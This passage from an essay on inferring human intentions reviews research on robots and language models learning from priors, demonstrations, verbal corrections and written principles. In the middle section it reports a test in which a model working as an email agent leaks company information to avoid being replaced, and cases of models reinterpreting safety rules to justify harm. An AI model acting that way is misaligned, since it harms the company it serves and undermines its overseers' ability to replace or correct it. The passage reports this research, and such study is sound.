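The robot can avoid this dead end by assigning a small probability to unlikely intentions, but someone with an unusual wish then has to supply more information than if the robot had assumed nothing. Farhadi and colleagues describe the same weakness in systems that infer what users of assistive robots want. Probabilistic methods depend on accurate priors, and methods that learn from data struggle with intentions outside that data.

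In Nixon's framework, the ideal case for the premise about representation is two agents with equal memory. They distinguish the same histories, so the critical rate between them is zero. The signal still has to convey which of these distinctions the other agent cares about, because sharing them doesn't reveal that.

### Language models as a source of prior knowledge

Researchers increasingly take this prior knowledge from language models. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses one to help a robot arm learn from demonstrations how to deliver a mug of coffee near a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene, including the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model marks which of these numbers matter. Training then penalises the reward function if its output changes when an unmarked number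 changes, which makes it less likely to rely on a coincidence in the demonstrations.

The simulated people in this test had 242 possible preferences, because each of five features could attract them, repel them or not matter, and at least one had to matter. Identifying a preference takes about 7.9 bits. The method did well with five demonstrations per preference. An earlier method, which used the instruction only as an extra input, needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to do as well.

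Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the unmarked numbers. This worked when the marks were correct but did poorly with the language model's own marks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Deleting a number has the same effect as giving an intention zero probability, since no later demonstration can bring it back. The penalty tolerated wrong marks better because demonstrations could still outweigh them.

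Selecting the right intention is harder when the instruction is vague. In a second test, the instruction left out either the object ("Stay away") or the relation ("Table"). A language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path and proposed what the person had meant. The right reading was among its proposals 76.4% of the time. Guessing would be right for a third of the instructions without an object and half of those without a relation, so the model had clearly used the demonstrations. The final robot results somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of proposals, and identifying that round requires knowing the right answers.

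These tests used GPT-4o and GPT-5, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But a better model can't always help. If a demonstration avoids both the laptop and the person, "Stay away" could refer to either.

A wrong interpretation can be very close to the right one. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function for a simulated walking robot. It correctly chose forward speed, upright posture and torso height, but it penalised walking faster than 1 metre per second and standing taller than 1.2 metres, neither of which was a mistake in the task. The robot learned more slowly with this function than with a crude reward for keeping its torso upright. On a different set of tasks, the language model's rewards were the best of the three starting points tested. An overseer who checked only which quantities the functions contained would have approved them in both cases.

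### When words teach better than demonstrations

People can also use language directly, which conveys much more than a click. The fast typist described earlier conveys about 5 bits per word, so "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" carries about 30 bits, the same as 30 perfect comparisons. Words can also refer to things that aren't present. Saying "If someone reaches in, stop" takes two seconds, while a demonstrator may have to wait 200 deliveries for a hand to appear.

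In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) compared the two ways of teaching in an online game. The game had eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and fill, and a hidden rule made each kind worth plus or minus one point. One player knew the values and taught a partner, either by chat or by playing the level while the partner watched. After ten rounds, the partner stated the value of each kind.

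Among the 208 pairs who finished, partners learned the rules better from chat than from demonstration, and the advantage of chat grew as the rules became more complex. Partners who learned from demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the real one. If their teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, they might decide that all triangles were good. The same kind of error would turn "avoid the laptop unless the cup has a lid" into "avoid the laptop".

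A second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested why chat worked. Some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colours, shapes or fills. In chat, these teachers had to write messages such as "top left the top 2 are negative", and their partners learned much less. Demonstrations worked as well as before, because a teacher can collect the good objects without knowing what they have in common. Teaching in words therefore depends on the two people having the same concepts. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier study by the same group, reached a similar conclusion and suggested starting with a demonstration and then correcting the details in words.

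Demonstrations also shifted effort from teachers to their partners. In the second experiment, teachers who demonstrated the more complex of the two rules found the game easy, while their partners found it hard. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023), which used simulated teachers and learners, having a less competent teacher harmed teaching through language less than teaching through demonstrations, though demonstrations may be better for simple tasks.

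### What words carry badly

The game involved rules that have short descriptions. Physical skills often don't. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, had an expert spend five minutes teaching people to strike sharp flakes from a piece of flint:

| Teaching | People | Usable flakes per person | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
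| Speech only | 23 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Gesture only | 27 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Speech and gesture | 11 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

People taught by speech alone did no better on any of the four measures than people who had no teaching. Adding speech to gesture made no reliable difference either. The untaught group and the group taught with both speech and gesture were small, so the experiment could have missed modest benefits. Still, the result makes sense for a skill that depends on the angle and force of a blow.

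Words are therefore good for conveying limits, exceptions and reasons, but poor for conveying forces, timing and the finer details of how to do something. "Hold the paper cup gently" doesn't specify how many newtons a robot should use, and "slowly" could mean 5 or 15 cm per second. A person can convey both force and speed by moving the robot's arm.

### Correcting a robot in words

In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the robot uses a typed correction to determine which features matter and demonstrations to determine how much weight to give each one.

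Suppose the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model first checks whether the robot's features already cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new feature, distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it. Next it infers a broader purpose and extends the feature to all electronics. Finally it removes features that now seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl. Adding features matters for the selection argument because the robot no longer needs a complete repertoire before anyone uses it.

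The researchers scored behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). Across seven scenarios in a small grid world, the three steps together scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00. The same language model scored between 0.64 and 0.99 when prompted to rewrite the whole list at once. So the result depended on how the software prompted the model as well as on the model's knowledge.

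Twelve people also typed corrections for simulated robots that carried coffee past electronics, a candle past tissues, or a bowling ball past a wineglass. They rated this method as better at understanding their intent than two alternatives. But the researchers had chosen the preferences, and nearly everyone shares all three. According to the paper, the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, if someone on a video call wants the robot to stay out of the camera's view, "all electronics" is the wrong generalisation. The method also ignores "even further" in "Stay even further away from the laptop", because it uses words only to choose features.

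### Written reasons and new situations

The remaining premise is that a selection still holds when the situation changes. Developers of language models have tested this most directly, because they write long documents about how a model should behave. OpenAI's document, for example, combines background values with explicit rules, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one copy on synthetic documents that attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a fondness for American things. After both rounds of training, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions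 on economic and cultural questions.

This supports part of the selection argument, since a narrow set of preferences changed the models' choices on subjects far from cheese. But the preferences alone could not select between the two values, because they fitted both equally well. The documents determined which value the models learned.

Reasons seem to help with more serious behaviour too. In another test, a model working as a company's email agent learns it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company information. Training on documents about the principles and then on examples of good behaviour cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on examples that included written reasoning cut it to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, the second model did about as well without the documents, so for that model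 the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples needed.

Li and colleagues also compared three documents built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In one model, such reinterpretation happened 20% of the time with the rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

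Examples without reasons can teach little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave reduced misbehaviour in very similar test scenarios only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well although it looked quite different from the tests.

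How long such effects last is less clear. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and another on as many about AIs that behave badly. After further training in reasoning, the two still differed in the expected direction on questions resembling the documents, but most of the difference had disappeared on more realistic tests in chat and as agents. The documents were mainly fictional scenarios, and neither model then received examples of the behaviour they described, so the result doesn't contradict the cheese experiment. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements did survive reinforcement learning, and *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports traits that carried over to unfamiliar situations in Gemini 3 Flash after training on both documents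 and chats. The evidence so far favours combining written reasons with examples over relying on either alone.

Models also repeat the reasons they have learned. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), one model was trained on pro-American rules presented as rules it had been assigned, and it justified its choices by citing its constitution. Another was trained on the values behind those rules, and it cited benefits to America. A model's explanation doesn't prove what caused its choice, so an overseer still has to test cases where the two reasons lead to different actions.

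### Choosing which question to ask

When several intentions remain plausible, the agent can ask. Merker and colleagues have their robot choose the question $Q$ that it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the weights $w$ the most:

$$Q^* = \arg\max_Q \big(H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q[H(w \mid q)]\big)$$

The quantity in brackets is the mutual information between the weights and the answer $q$, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ averages over the possible answers. The rule works for spoken questions as well as for pairs of clips. Suppose someone says "Stay away" and the robot thinks they mean the laptop with probability 50%, the person 25% and the table 25%. Asking "Do you mean the laptop?" gains the robot 1 bit on average, and "Do you mean the table?" gains it 0.81. "Away from what?" gains it the full 1.5 bits, because the answer can be any of the three.

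A question that yields less information can be more worth asking. If the person is equally likely to prefer either side of the laptop, asking which one gains the robot one bit. But if choosing the wrong side loses only 0.2 points, the answer is worth 0.1 points on average. If the robot is already 95% sure that it should stop for a hand, asking gains only 0.29 bit, but if a mistake loses 100 points, the answer is worth 5 points on average. If each interruption loses the person 1 point, the robot should ask only about the hand.

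Prior knowledge also makes questions more efficient. In simulations by Merker and colleagues, a robot scored 13% higher after five questions than with the standard method when it targeted neglected features and used a language model to set aside irrelevant objects, such as an apple. But when it wrongly treated a well-taught feature as uncertain, it discarded good information from the demonstrations and started from a worse estimate.

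Answering comparison questions takes less physical effort than guiding the arm by hand, but it is less clear that it takes less mental effort. On the NASA workload questionnaire, people who answered comparisons rated physical demand at 3.8 on average, while a separate group who did the guiding rated it at 31.7. Without the physical scale, overall workload was 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for hand guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 12 people in each group.

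### Whose assumptions fill the gaps

In all of these cases, the person leaves much unsaid, so a critic can object that the model's training fills the gaps and the person only appears to have chosen the result. The cheese experiment is good evidence for this objection, because whoever wrote the documents determined what the model learned from the preferences. Kutasov and colleagues think something similar happens by accident. They suspect that where safety training is sparse, a model falls back on what its original training text, including science fiction, led it to expect of an AI.

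People rely on unstated assumptions with one another too. Someone who asks a colleague to put the coffee by the notebook expects the colleague to keep it off the laptop without being told. Chat worked in the experiments by Sumers and colleagues only because teacher and learner saw the same colours and shapes. Short instructions depend on the listener filling gaps, so filling them can't be a fault in itself. It matters whether the person giving the instruction would agree with the assumptions used to fill them.

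This answers the objection for common wishes but not for unusual ones. A colleague can usually see when a video call is going on, and different colleagues make different mistakes. But if a single model supplies the assumptions for 1,000 overseers and is right about 990 of them, the other ten get the wrong behaviour every time. Those ten also need 16.6 bits to correct it, and they may not know what to correct because they can't see the robot's assumptions.

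An agent could state the few assumptions that most affect its plan before it starts. Users reject Claude Code's written plans far more often than its single commands, perhaps partly because a plan shows them what the agent has assumed. If the robot says "I'll keep the cup away from the laptop unless it has a lid", the person on the video call has something specific to object to.
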